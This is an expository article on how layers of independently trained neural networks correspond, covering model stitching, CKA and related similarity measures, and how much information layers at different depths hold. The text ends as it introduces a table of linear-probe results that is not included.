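# Layer correspondence between independently trained neural networks, and what stitching shows about depth

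## What does it mean for a layer in one network to match a layer in another?

A deep neural network computes its answer in stages. An image or a stretch of text goes in as a list of numbers, each stage turns the list it receives into a new list, and the last stage produces an answer, such as a label for the image or a guess at the next word. The stages are the network's layers. The list that a layer produces for a given input is the layer's representation of that input, the numbers in it are activations, and the unit behind each number is a neuron. (Many image networks have channels instead, each of which produces one number at every position of a grid.)

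Layer correspondence is how the layers of two independently trained neural networks line up. In the standard case, the networks have the same architecture, with the same number of layers and the same layer shapes, and learn the same task from different random starting weights. Such networks usually perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts, and the copies named the right object in between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation photographs. Similar scores don't show whether the networks also work alike internally. A natural guess is that they do, layer by layer, so that layer 5 of one network has a match in the other, most likely layer 5 rather than layer 12.

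Testing that guess takes some care because "match" can mean several things. Two layers might be interchangeable, so that one can replace the other and the network still works. They might hold the same information about the input. Or they might encode that information in the same way, representing the same inputs as similar and the same differences as large. Layers can easily match in one sense but not another. The raw pixels of a photograph hold all the information any later layer could hold about it, but they would be a very poor substitute for the last layer of a classifier.

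### Blocks, and where researchers cut

Most networks in this literature consist of blocks with a shortcut around them. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), where a residual block turns its input $x$ into

$$y = F(x) + x.$$

$F$ is a short stack of ordinary operations, and the block adds $F$'s output to the block's input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do the same. *NinaXander* (2026), a study of joining language models from different families, writes the output of block $\ell$ as $h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h^{\ell-1})$, where $f_\ell$ first mixes information across tokens (words or pieces of words) and then transforms the features at each token's position. The running sum that passes from block to block is called the residual stream.

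In stitching experiments, a "layer" is usually the output of one whole block, because the end of a block is a convenient place to read activations or cut a network in two. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, cut only between blocks, although they note that one could also cut inside them. Counting blocks gives a network fewer layers. For example, ResNet-18, a standard small image network, has eight residual blocks.

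### Why neurons do not correspond by number

The obvious way to compare two layers is to put neuron 17 of one beside neuron 17 of the other. It fails because the numbering is arbitrary. Take the feed-forward part of a transformer block, which computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $\phi$ acts on each neuron separately. Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which only reorders a list. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, write out what happens when $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^{\top}$ replace $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$. The neurons now come in a new order, the next set of weights reads them in that new order, and the output is exactly what it was. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) gives the same statement for every hidden layer of a fully connected network. A layer of 512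 neurons has 512! equivalent orderings, and nothing in a random start favours one of them.

Reordering units is not enough to align two networks. Li and colleagues correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another, then paired the units in two ways, one that let two units share a partner and one that didn't. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Where the two pairings differed, the one without sharing often had much weaker correlations. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for a group of features, such as faces, where the other uses five, so the sixth unit ends up with an almost unrelated partner. They concluded more broadly that separately trained networks share small subspaces (sets of directions in activation space) but not the particular axes each network uses to represent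 them.

In a transformer, the axes of the residual stream are even less constrained. RMSNorm, a common form of normalisation, divides a vector by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change. So if every matrix that writes to the stream applies the same rotation, and every matrix that reads from it undoes that rotation, the entire stream is rotated but the network computes the same function as before. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisation methods, derives this as an exact symmetry. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) looked for this symmetry in nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model. McCann fitted a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into more readable features and rebuilds them from those features) to one copy. It rebuilt another copy's activations worse than a constant guess at their average would have. After a single fitted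 rotation, the fraction of variance it explained came within 0.025 of its score on the original copy. This is what one would expect from the algebra, though the models are tiny by present standards.

Feeding one network's activations directly into another therefore works poorly. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) tested this as a baseline in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They measured cross-entropy, a loss that grows as the predictions diverge from the second network's own. It averaged 6.99 for a plain ten-layer network and 4.69 for a ResNet-20, both worse than the $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ that would result from assigning equal probability to all ten classes.

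Common ancestry changes the picture. *Represented but misread*, a 2026 study of how further training alters language models, joined *Represented but misread* (2026)

One study joined a base model, Apertus, directly to its own fine-tuned descendant, which had started from the same weights. The hybrid took the first 8 of its 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the descendant, and it did at least as well as the base model on the study's discrimination test. Networks trained from separate random starts don't share this history, so they need a stitching layer to translate between them.

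### Building a stitched network

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the translator in 2015, and the technique now goes by the name of model stitching. It takes two trained networks, a sender $A$ and a receiver $B$. Cut the sender after layer $i$ and keep the early part, $A_{\le i}$. Cut the receiver after layer $j$ and keep the late part, $B_{>j}$. Freeze the weights of both. Between them insert a small trainable map $S$, the stitch. For an input $x$, the stitched network computes

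$$C(x) = B_{>j}\big(S(A_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

The expected representation is $B_{\le j}(x)$, which the receiver would have produced on its own at the point where the stitch comes in. The stitch replaces it with the supplied representation, $S(A_{\le i}(x))$.

The two cuts can be at different depths. Suppose both networks have eight blocks. With $i=6$ and $j=2$, an image passes through six blocks of the sender and then blocks 3 to 8 of the receiver, twelve in all. With $i=2$ and $j=6$, it passes through four.

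The score is how well the stitched network does on test inputs. Bansal and colleagues report a stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's loss minus the intact receiver's loss. Csiszárik and colleagues often divide the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) uses plain accuracy, which does little harm because all the trained networks in the paper score above 90%.

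The stitch is usually an affine map, $Wx + b$, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A convolutional image network keeps its activations on a grid, and the stitch applies the same map to the channels at every position, which is called a 1×1 convolution. With 64 channels on each side of the stitch, it has $64 \times 64 + 64 = 4{,}160$ trainable numbers, whatever the size of the grid. In a transformer, the same map acts on every token. In both cases the stitch can reorder, rotate, rescale and blend features, but it cannot carry information from one position to another. If the two grids differ in size, the activations must also be resized. Hernandez and colleagues copy values to enlarge a grid and use a convolution with a larger stride to shrink one, while Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, interpolate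 before the 1×1 convolution.

### Why the stitch has to be weak

A powerful enough stitch would solve the task on its own. It could work out the answer from almost any activations and give the receiver something that produces that answer, so the score would reveal very little about the sender. Bansal and colleagues demonstrate this with an extreme case. When they retrain the receiver's whole upper part, the result can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one.

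Besides keeping the stitch simple, they stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained one as a safeguard. If this combination performs well, the stitch itself must have learned the task. It mostly performed poorly, especially when the cut came late. Hernandez and colleagues ran the same control on their small ResNets and got low accuracy almost everywhere, with exceptions in the corners of the grid. When the untrained sender contributes only its first layer or so and the stitch enters the receiver early, the stitch can roughly undo the random layers, so a good score there is weak evidence that the layers match.

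Large pretrained models need another control. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched vision models that had never been trained on the test task. They used a two-layer nonlinear stitch, so some of the gain could have come from the stitch adapting to the task. To test this, they inserted an identical stitch at the same depth into each model alone. The stitched pairs still performed better.

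### Two ways to train it

Csiszárik and colleagues named the two main training methods. Task loss matching trains the stitch so that the whole stitched network gives correct answers:

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(B_{>j}(S(A_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, usually cross-entropy. A variant replaces $y$ with the receiver's output $B(x)$, so that the stitched network learns to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. Csiszárik and colleagues found that the two versions gave highly correlated results. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) found that they can behave differently and treats them separately.

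Direct matching ignores the answers and fits the supplied representation to the expected one:

$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big\lVert S(A_{\le i}(x)) - B_{\le j}(x)\big\rVert\Big].$$

Fitting an affine stitch this way is essentially linear regression, and Balogh and Jelasity solve it in one step from 100 training images. The researcher uses the late part of the receiver only after the fit, to test how well the stitched network performs.

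Task loss matching and direct matching can give different results, and Athanasiadis and colleagues explain why. Task loss matching may be too lenient because it accepts any representation that leads the receiver to the right answer, however odd, and Balogh and Jelasity found some very odd ones. Direct matching may be too strict because it penalizes errors of the same size equally, whether or not the receiver's later layers depend on the direction of the error.

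Direct matching also takes less compute, which matters for language models. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* to feed activations from layer 6 of GPT-2 small into layer 10 of GPT-2 medium. The stitched model's next-token loss was 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. So the later layers of GPT-2 medium could use the small model's activations, but they did not make up for the small model's limits.

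### Comparing layers without a stitch

Other measures compare two sets of activations without running a joined network. The best known is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, brought to the comparison of neural networks. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks. Let $X$ hold the activations of one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, let $Y$ hold those of the other layer, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is then

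$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the two layers treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. The intuition comes from an identity: the numerator equals the sum of the entrywise products of $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, and each of those matrices is a table of how alike every two inputs look to one layer. Rotating or reordering the neurons leaves the tables unchanged, so CKA has no need of a translator.

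CKA and stitching use different criteria for a match. Appending a thousand columns of random noise to a representation lowers CKA, but a stitch can learn to discard the noise, as Bansal and colleagues point out. CKA is also symmetric, whereas stitching can succeed when layer $i$ replaces layer $j$ and fail in the reverse direction.

### One-to-one correspondence

Whatever the measure, the scores for all pairs of layers fit in a grid, the similarity matrix, with a row for each sender layer and a column for each receiver layer. Write $s(i,j)$ for the score in row $i$ and column $j$, and $m(i)$ for the column where row $i$ is highest. Hernandez and colleagues set down what they expected such a matrix to look like, and their expectation makes a usable definition. The layers are in one-to-one correspondence if there is some non-negligible margin $\varepsilon$ for which

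$$s(i,j) < s(i,m(i)) - \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } j \neq m(i),$$

$$m(i) \neq m(i') \quad \text{whenever } i \neq i'.$$

In words, each sender layer's best match is better than every other receiver layer by more than $\varepsilon$, and no two sender layers share a best match.

The margin $\varepsilon$ matters because a search for the best match always returns a layer, even if the runner-up scores almost as well. Chen and colleagues used such a search to pick their layer pairs, taking the receiver layer that correlated best with a fixed sender layer. This is a sensible way to find a good partner, but it doesn't establish whether that partner is the only one. A reasonable $\varepsilon$ has to exceed the variation that comes from training the same stitch twice or from starting the networks at different random weights.

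The second condition cannot hold for every layer when the sender has more layers than the receiver, because there are too few receiver layers for each sender layer to have its own partner. Hernandez and colleagues therefore expected it to hold only for most layers.

People often mean something looser when they say that layers match. They may mean that order is preserved, so that the best match never moves earlier as the sender layer gets later, though two sender layers may share a match. They may mean that relative depth is preserved, so that a layer halfway through a 12-layer network fits best about halfway through a 24-layer one. Or they may mean that each layer matches a band of several neighbouring layers. All three could be true without any layer having a partner of its own. The definition also permits matches in a scrambled order, which hardly anyone expects.

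Two invented examples show how the definition applies. Both compare a four-layer sender with a four-layer receiver, and each entry is the accuracy of a stitched network. The first example has the diagonal pattern.

| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 | Receiver 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Sender 2 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| Sender 3 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
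| Sender 4 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.91 |

The best matches are receiver layers 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are all different. They beat their runners-up by 0.29, 0.26, 0.29 and 0.26, so both conditions hold for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.26.

The second has the triangle pattern that Hernandez and colleagues found, in which each sender layer scores high with every receiver layer at its own depth or earlier.

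| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 | Receiver 3 | Receiver 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Sender 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Sender 3 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Sender 4 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

Sender layer 1 still has a clear best match, with a lead of 0.43. The leads for the other three sender layers are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, so with $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 the margin condition fails in three of the four rows. The best matches for sender layers 1 to 4 are now receiver layers 1, 1, 2 and 3. Sender layers 1 and 2 share a best match, which breaks the second condition, and receiver layer 4 is not the best match for any sender layer.

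The sharing of best matches is a less robust failure than the missing margin. A rerun might shift a few entries by 0.02, and the best matches could then be 1, 2, 3 and 4 again, with none shared. The margin would still be missing, but anyone who recorded only the best match in each row could mistake this matrix for the first one.

The triangle preserves the order of depth, since the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3 never decreases. Each layer also still works at its own relative depth, though it works at other depths too. The run of high scores grows from one column in the first row to four in the last, so a band of fixed width does not describe the matrix.

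The diagonal entries are 0.91, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91 in both matrices. An experiment that stitches only same-numbered layers measures just these four numbers, so it cannot distinguish the two patterns.

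## Why did researchers expect each layer to have one partner?

Most of the early evidence came from joining or comparing same-numbered layers. These matched well, which made it easy to conclude that layers pair off one by one. The idea also fit a plausible account that Hernandez and colleagues call the standard narrative. In this account, every layer loses some of the image's fine detail, so a layer should match a couple of close neighbours at most.

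### The first stitched networks

Two networks trained on the same photographs end up with different weights. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced stitching to test whether such differences are real or only apparent.

Their receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers (Conv1 to Conv5) followed by three fully connected ones. It had learned to name objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The senders had a similar structure but different training. One had also learned from ImageNet, another from Places (a collection of scenes), and another from a mixture of the two. Lenc and Vedaldi cut sender and receiver after the same convolutional layer and trained a linear stitch to get the ImageNet labels right. AlexNet on its own gave a wrong first guess on 43% of the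 validation images. The stitched networks had these error rates:

| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Conv2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Conv3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Conv4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Conv5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

With no stitch at all, the error was above 99%.

Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are generic image codes and that Conv5 is more specific to the task. The Places column fits this conclusion best, since its Conv5 was specialised for scenes and the receiver classified objects. But the ImageNet sender also lost 7 points at Conv5, so a difference in task can't fully explain the loss.

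If layers grow more specialised with depth, it seems natural that each should have its own counterpart. The table doesn't test this, because every entry joins a layer to the layer with the same number. It can't show whether Conv4 would have done just as well in Conv2's place. Lenc and Vedaldi first tried stitches between different depths in a longer journal version in 2019.

### Layer identification becomes a test

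In the same year, Kornblith and colleagues turned the assumption into a test for similarity measures. They proposed that, when two networks have the same architecture but are trained from different random starts, a good measure should score each layer of the first as most similar to the same-numbered layer of the second.

The researchers trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They left the output layer out of the comparison and searched for each remaining layer's match in each of the other nine networks. This made 810 searches with nine candidates each, so random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

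The main alternatives to CKA were variants of canonical correlation analysis, or CCA. CCA finds a weighted sum of neurons in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next such pair, and so on, and averages the correlations. SVCCA first drops the directions in which a layer's activations vary least. PWCCA keeps all directions but gives more weight to those that account for more of the activations. Kornblith and colleagues also tried linear regression, which is similar to direct matching, and a version of CKA that compares inputs using a Gaussian function of their distance.

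They also ran the test on ten copies of a transformer that translates English to German. They compared the 12 sublayers of the encoder, each of which is the attention or feed-forward half of a block. The table gives the percentage of searches that led to the same-numbered layer. The transformer figures are for activations read from the residual stream.

| Measure | Image network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
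| CCA (squared correlations) | 10.6 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (squared correlations) | 15.1 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA (middle width setting) | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Random guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 |

On the image network, linear CKA failed in about six of 810 searches, while CCA and PWCCA did no better than guessing.

The algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let $u_i$ be the principal directions of variation in one layer's activations across the inputs, and let $\lambda_i$ be the variance along each. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for the other layer, and let $p$ be the number of neurons in the narrower of the two. Then

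$$\mathrm{CCA} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i, v_j\rangle^2, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

CCA counts a direction with almost no variance as much as the one with the most, whereas CKA weights each pair of directions by how much both layers vary along them. This weighting matters because separately trained networks agree mainly on their high-variance directions. In the layer just before the output, Kornblith and colleagues found a shared subspace of only about ten dimensions, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10.

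They also proved a more general limit. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison, an invertible linear map can turn its table of activations into practically any other table of the same size. A measure unaffected by such maps therefore gives every such layer the same score. This matters for stitching because an affine stitch can undo any invertible linear map of the channels. In that respect stitching is closer to CCA than to CKA, although whether the stitched network works still depends on the receiver's frozen layers.

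The 99.3% result is good evidence that layers in this one architecture correspond one-to-one, in the sense that matching layers encode inputs the same way. The test ignores how much more similar the best match is than the other layers, but if that gap were small compared with the variation between training runs, there would have been many more than six mistakes. The result doesn't rule out that the layers are interchangeable, because CKA doesn't involve running one layer in place of another.

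The transformer column makes the test look less dependable for ranking measures. Every measure did better than chance there, and Kornblith and colleagues counted them all as passing. But linear CKA, which clearly did best on the image network, scored more than 20 points below plain CCA on the transformer.

### Same-depth stitching in 2021

Two groups independently took up stitching again in 2021. Bansal and colleagues described two extreme possibilities. Successful networks might be like snowflakes, each with its own incompatible internals, or they might all arrive at roughly the same internals. Bansal's group called the second possibility the Anna Karenina scenario, after the opening line of Tolstoy's novel.

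Bansal and colleagues replaced the first block of one network with the first block of another, then the first two blocks, and so on, training a new stitch each time. This gives a chain of hybrids from one network to the other. If every hybrid has a test loss comparable to the original's, the two networks are "stitching-connected". The researchers conjectured that almost all pairs of networks from the same training procedure are stitching-connected, at least for natural architectures and data.

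Their CIFAR-10 experiments used pairs of ResNet-18s at three widths, a much deeper ResNet-164, a plain five-layer convolutional network and a vision transformer. Stitching two networks trained from different random starts added at most 3 percentage points of error. The result was similar when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images.

Stitching also worked between networks trained in very different ways. On ImageNet, Bansal and colleagues joined senders trained without labels, using SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, to a receiver trained with ordinary supervision. Accuracy fell by at most 5 points. In another experiment, the sender was trained either only to separate animals from objects or on labels of which half were random. The first half of its layers still worked as well in a normal CIFAR-10 classifier as the classifier's own first half. The sender's layers failed as a replacement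 only when all its labels were random.

The control with an untrained sender did badly mainly at late cuts, so the good scores at late cuts are the informative ones. CKA also rates the early layers of a trained network as similar to those of an untrained one. The perfect Conv1 row in Lenc and Vedaldi's table calls for caution for the same reason.

Csiszárik and colleagues used a ten-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They also used Inception V1, a larger image network, on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces with 40 yes-or-no attributes each. With task loss matching, the stitched ResNet-20s came close to the receiver's accuracy at nearly every cut. They did worst at the cut after the first convolution, where they kept 80% of the receiver's accuracy, which goes against the idea that earlier layers are always easier to exchange.

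Stitching together two CelebA networks with different random starts kept between 99.84% and 100.08% of the receiver's accuracy. With a sender trained on ImageNet, the figure fell from 99.77% at the earliest cut to 97.02% at the latest. These percentages make the stitch look better than it is, because giving the most common answer for every attribute would already reach 87.63% of the receiver's accuracy, as Csiszárik and colleagues point out. Measured from that baseline, the latest cut kept about three quarters of what the receiver had gained by training.

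Both groups found a working partner for nearly every layer they tried. But Bansal and colleagues cut both networks at the same layer to make each hybrid, and so did Csiszárik and colleagues, except in a layer-by-layer check in an appendix. In a pair of ResNet-18s, with eight blocks each, same-depth stitching covers 8 of the 64 possible pairs. Testing the other 56 would show whether each layer has only one working partner.

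Stitching only at equal depths was sensible. The hybrid has the same number of layers as the original networks, and the activation grids already have the same size. Bansal and colleagues were also asking whether separate training runs end up with similar internals, and for that question it is enough that same-numbered layers fit.

Stitching and CKA also sometimes give conflicting results for the same pair of layers, so citing both doesn't simply strengthen the case for matching layers. Across the architectures that Bansal and colleagues compared, CKA between same-numbered layers varied widely and could fall to 0, even where stitching lowered accuracy by 3 points or less.

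### An argument from hard tasks

Yamins and Nayebi's *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical reason to expect matching layers. The idea is that harder tasks leave fewer solutions open to a network of a given size, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. Rosa Cao and Yamins argued this informally in 2024, and the newer paper proves a version of it.

It distinguishes two kinds of match. In a weak match, an affine map that loses no information carries one network's activations at layer $r$ exactly onto the other's, for every input $x$:

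$$z_r^B(x) = T_r\, z_r^A(x) + a_r.$$

In a strong match, the individual neurons also pair up, each a rescaled copy of its partner.

The first theorem is that if two networks match weakly at two consecutive layers, then the neurons the task uses in the earlier layer must match strongly. The proof relies on the nonlinearity between the layers. ReLU, the most common one, sets negative values to zero, so each neuron leaves a kink in the next layer's activations where its value crosses zero. If the two networks used different neurons, the kinks would fall in different places, and no affine map could line up the next layers.

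The second theorem concerns two networks of the same depth that match weakly at a final layer $s$ and whose layers are minimal, which roughly means that no neuron is redundant. Except for a set of weight settings with zero volume, these networks match strongly at every earlier layer that meets the conditions. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

Real networks never match exactly, so there is an approximate version. Let $e_s$ be the mismatch at the final layer, $d_r$ the number of neurons in layer $r$, and $L_\ell$ a bound on how much the mismatch can grow in one step back to layer $\ell$. If $e_s$ is small enough, the share of neurons in layer $r$ that fail to match with accuracy $\theta$ is at most

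$$\frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{L_r L_{r+1}\cdots L_{s-1}\; e_s}{1-\theta}\right)^{2}.$$

The guarantee is weak when the product of the constants $L_\ell$ is large. If every $L_\ell$ were 2, going back ten layers would multiply the squared mismatch by about a million, and the guarantee would be useless unless the networks agreed almost perfectly at the end. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate these constants for real architectures. They also leave open whether trained networks are close to minimal, and whether training tends to push weights towards the exceptional settings.

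For transformers, the result is weaker in the residual stream, where layers match through affine maps but individual coordinates need not pair up. This match is still enough for an affine stitch between blocks.

The main theorem assumes that layer $r$ in one network corresponds to layer $r$ in the other. The claim that early layers match early ones, middle layers match middle ones and late layers match late ones comes from Yamins and Nayebi's review of published experiments on image networks. They find a similar but less consistent pattern in language models, where layers often align by relative depth. An appendix extends the theorem to cases where the neurons in one layer have partners spread over a window of nearby layers, so the layer no longer has a single partner.

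The conditions give some support to uniqueness if the match has to be exact. Suppose layer 5 of one network matched both layer 5 and layer 6 of the other in the weak sense. Those two layers would then be affine images of each other, so the nonlinearity between them would have done nothing, which contradicts the assumption that the task uses it. But task loss matching only requires a right answer at the end, so even if the theorems apply in full, they don't rule out that a layer works well in several places.

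### Grading the measures by the assumption

Kornblith and colleagues presented layer identification as a sanity check, which is a reasonable first test of a new measure. Researchers soon gave it more weight. Csiszárik and colleagues concentrated on CKA because the other measures had failed to identify layers. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) counted success at layer identification among CKA's advantages, then showed with five ResNet-18s that an adjusted form of CKA also succeeds. Balogh and Jelasity later repeated the test on residual networks and transformers. Yamins and Nayebi cite CKA's reliable identification of layers as part of the evidence for an ordered match between networks.

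The reasoning was circular by that point, because researchers preferred CKA on the grounds that it produced the result they expected, and then cited that result as a finding.

The 2019 result still has some value as evidence. Same-numbered layers nearly always scored highest, and CKA's formula doesn't use layer numbers, so the pattern is a real fact about those ten networks. Kornblith and colleagues also had separate grounds for distrusting some of the other measures, such as the theorem about wide layers. But the test can't justify dismissing a measure only because it finds several good partners for a layer, or a different one from the expected one. If a late layer stitched well into many earlier positions, that could mean either that stitching is a poor measure of similarity or that the assumption is wrong. The test can't settle which, because it judges measures by whether their results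 match the assumption.

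## Do distant layers of one network hold different information?

One-to-one correspondence requires that every layer have a good match in the other network and that the layers within each network differ from one another. If layers 6 and 7 of the receiver are nearly the same, a sender layer that matches one will also match the other. Layers far apart in depth are usually assumed to hold different information, and therefore to differ.

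Whether distant layers hold different information depends on what "hold" means. It could refer to what someone with unlimited computing power could recover about the input from a layer's activations, what a simple predictor can extract from them, or their geometry, meaning which inputs the layer places close together and which far apart. Two layers can be identical by one of these standards and very different by another.

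### What could be recovered in principle

A layer computes its output from the layer before it and from nothing else, so it can't add information about the input. Information theory states this as the data processing inequality. If $X$ is the input and $H_k$ is the representation at layer $k$, then

$$I(X; H_{k+1}) \le I(X; H_k),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality needs a clean cut through the network, since a shortcut around layer $k$ could deliver something that layer $k$ had lost. In a transformer it holds only for all token positions taken together, because attention can bring new information to any single position.

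A later layer can hold as much information about the input as an earlier one. It holds less only if the layers in between give the same representation to inputs that the earlier layer represented differently. Some common operations, such as ReLU, can do this, so a classifier might work by discarding irrelevant detail layer by layer.

Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, showed that a good classifier can keep everything until its final step. Their network splits each representation into two halves, $x_j$ and $\tilde{x}_j$, and each block computes

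$$x_{j+1} = S\,\tilde{x}_j, \qquad \tilde{x}_{j+1} = x_j + F(\tilde{x}_j).$$

$F$ is an ordinary stack of convolutions, and $S$ only rearranges values. Running the block backwards means undoing $S$ to get $\tilde{x}_j$, recomputing $F(\tilde{x}_j)$, and subtracting it from $\tilde{x}_{j+1}$. This leaves $x_j$, so the block is reversible even if $F$ is not.

A version of Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network with 181 million parameters had a 24.7% error rate on ImageNet, the same as a standard 50-layer ResNet with 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters had 26.7%. When they ran this smaller network backwards from its last convolutional layer, the recovered images differed from the originals by about three parts in a million. This shows that a classifier doesn't need to lose information before that layer, though ordinary ResNets may still lose it. Earlier attempts to reconstruct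 images from ordinary classifiers had lost a lot of detail.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied standard transformer language models, which predict each token from the ones before it. They proved that such a model has zero probability, over its random starting weights, of giving two different prompts the same final representation.

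The proof starts from the fact that the parts of such a transformer are very smooth (real-analytic) functions of its weights. For any two prompts, the weight settings that give both the same final representation therefore either include every setting or have zero volume. It is easy to construct a setting that separates the prompts, so the volume is zero, and random starting weights will miss these settings. A step of gradient descent can't map a region with positive volume into a set with zero volume, so training doesn't make the representations coincide either. The network computes its final representation from each earlier layer in turn, so no earlier layer can have given two prompts the same representation.

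Nikolaou and colleagues also compared 100,000 prompts with one another, about 5 billion comparisons in all, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest prompts were 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then recovered prompts from the activations at every token position of one layer in GPT-2 small. Their algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the activations at the first position, then moves on to the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, each 20 tokens long.

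The result doesn't rule out collisions built by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) also notes that the claim holds only for a restricted set of inputs, such as real token sequences, because transformers aren't invertible for arbitrary inputs. The theorem reveals little about what training does, because it applies equally to a network with random weights. Even there, collisions are unlikely because there are only finitely many prompts of limited length, and finitely many points in a continuous space rarely coincide by accident.

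Still, it shows that the first and last blocks of a language model hold the same recoverable information about the prompt. They can differ only in how they arrange that information or how easy it is to use.

### What a simple predictor can extract

An encrypted message contains everything in the original text, but it is useless to anyone who can't break the cipher. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that takes the predictor's limits into account. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let $f[x](y)$ be the probability that predictor $f$ gives to the true target $y$ when it receives $x$, and $f[\varnothing](y)$ the probability it gives when it receives nothing. The usable information in $X$ about $Y$ is

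$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big] \;-\; \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big].$$

This is the lowest loss that a permitted predictor can reach by guessing blind, minus the lowest loss it can reach with the representation.

In an invented example with ten equally common classes, guessing uniformly gives a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. If the best linear classifier has a loss of 1.80 on layer 2 and 0.30 on layer 8, the layers hold 0.50 and 2.00 units of linearly usable information about the class. Mutual information with the class couldn't increase like this, because layer 8 is computed entirely from layer 2. Usable information can increase because the layers in between apply nonlinear transformations that a linear classifier can't. If the predictor is unrestricted, usable information becomes mutual information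 and the data processing inequality applies again.

Whether two layers hold different usable information depends on both the target and the predictor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes the same point about representations in general, arguing that two that appear distinct under a rigid predictor may be identical under a more flexible one.

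The standard way to measure what is linearly usable is a probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. A probe takes the activations $h_k$ of one layer in a frozen network and predicts the class as $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh_k + b)$, where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Only $W$ and $b$ are trainable. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, after averaging each channel over the image. The error rates fell with depth:

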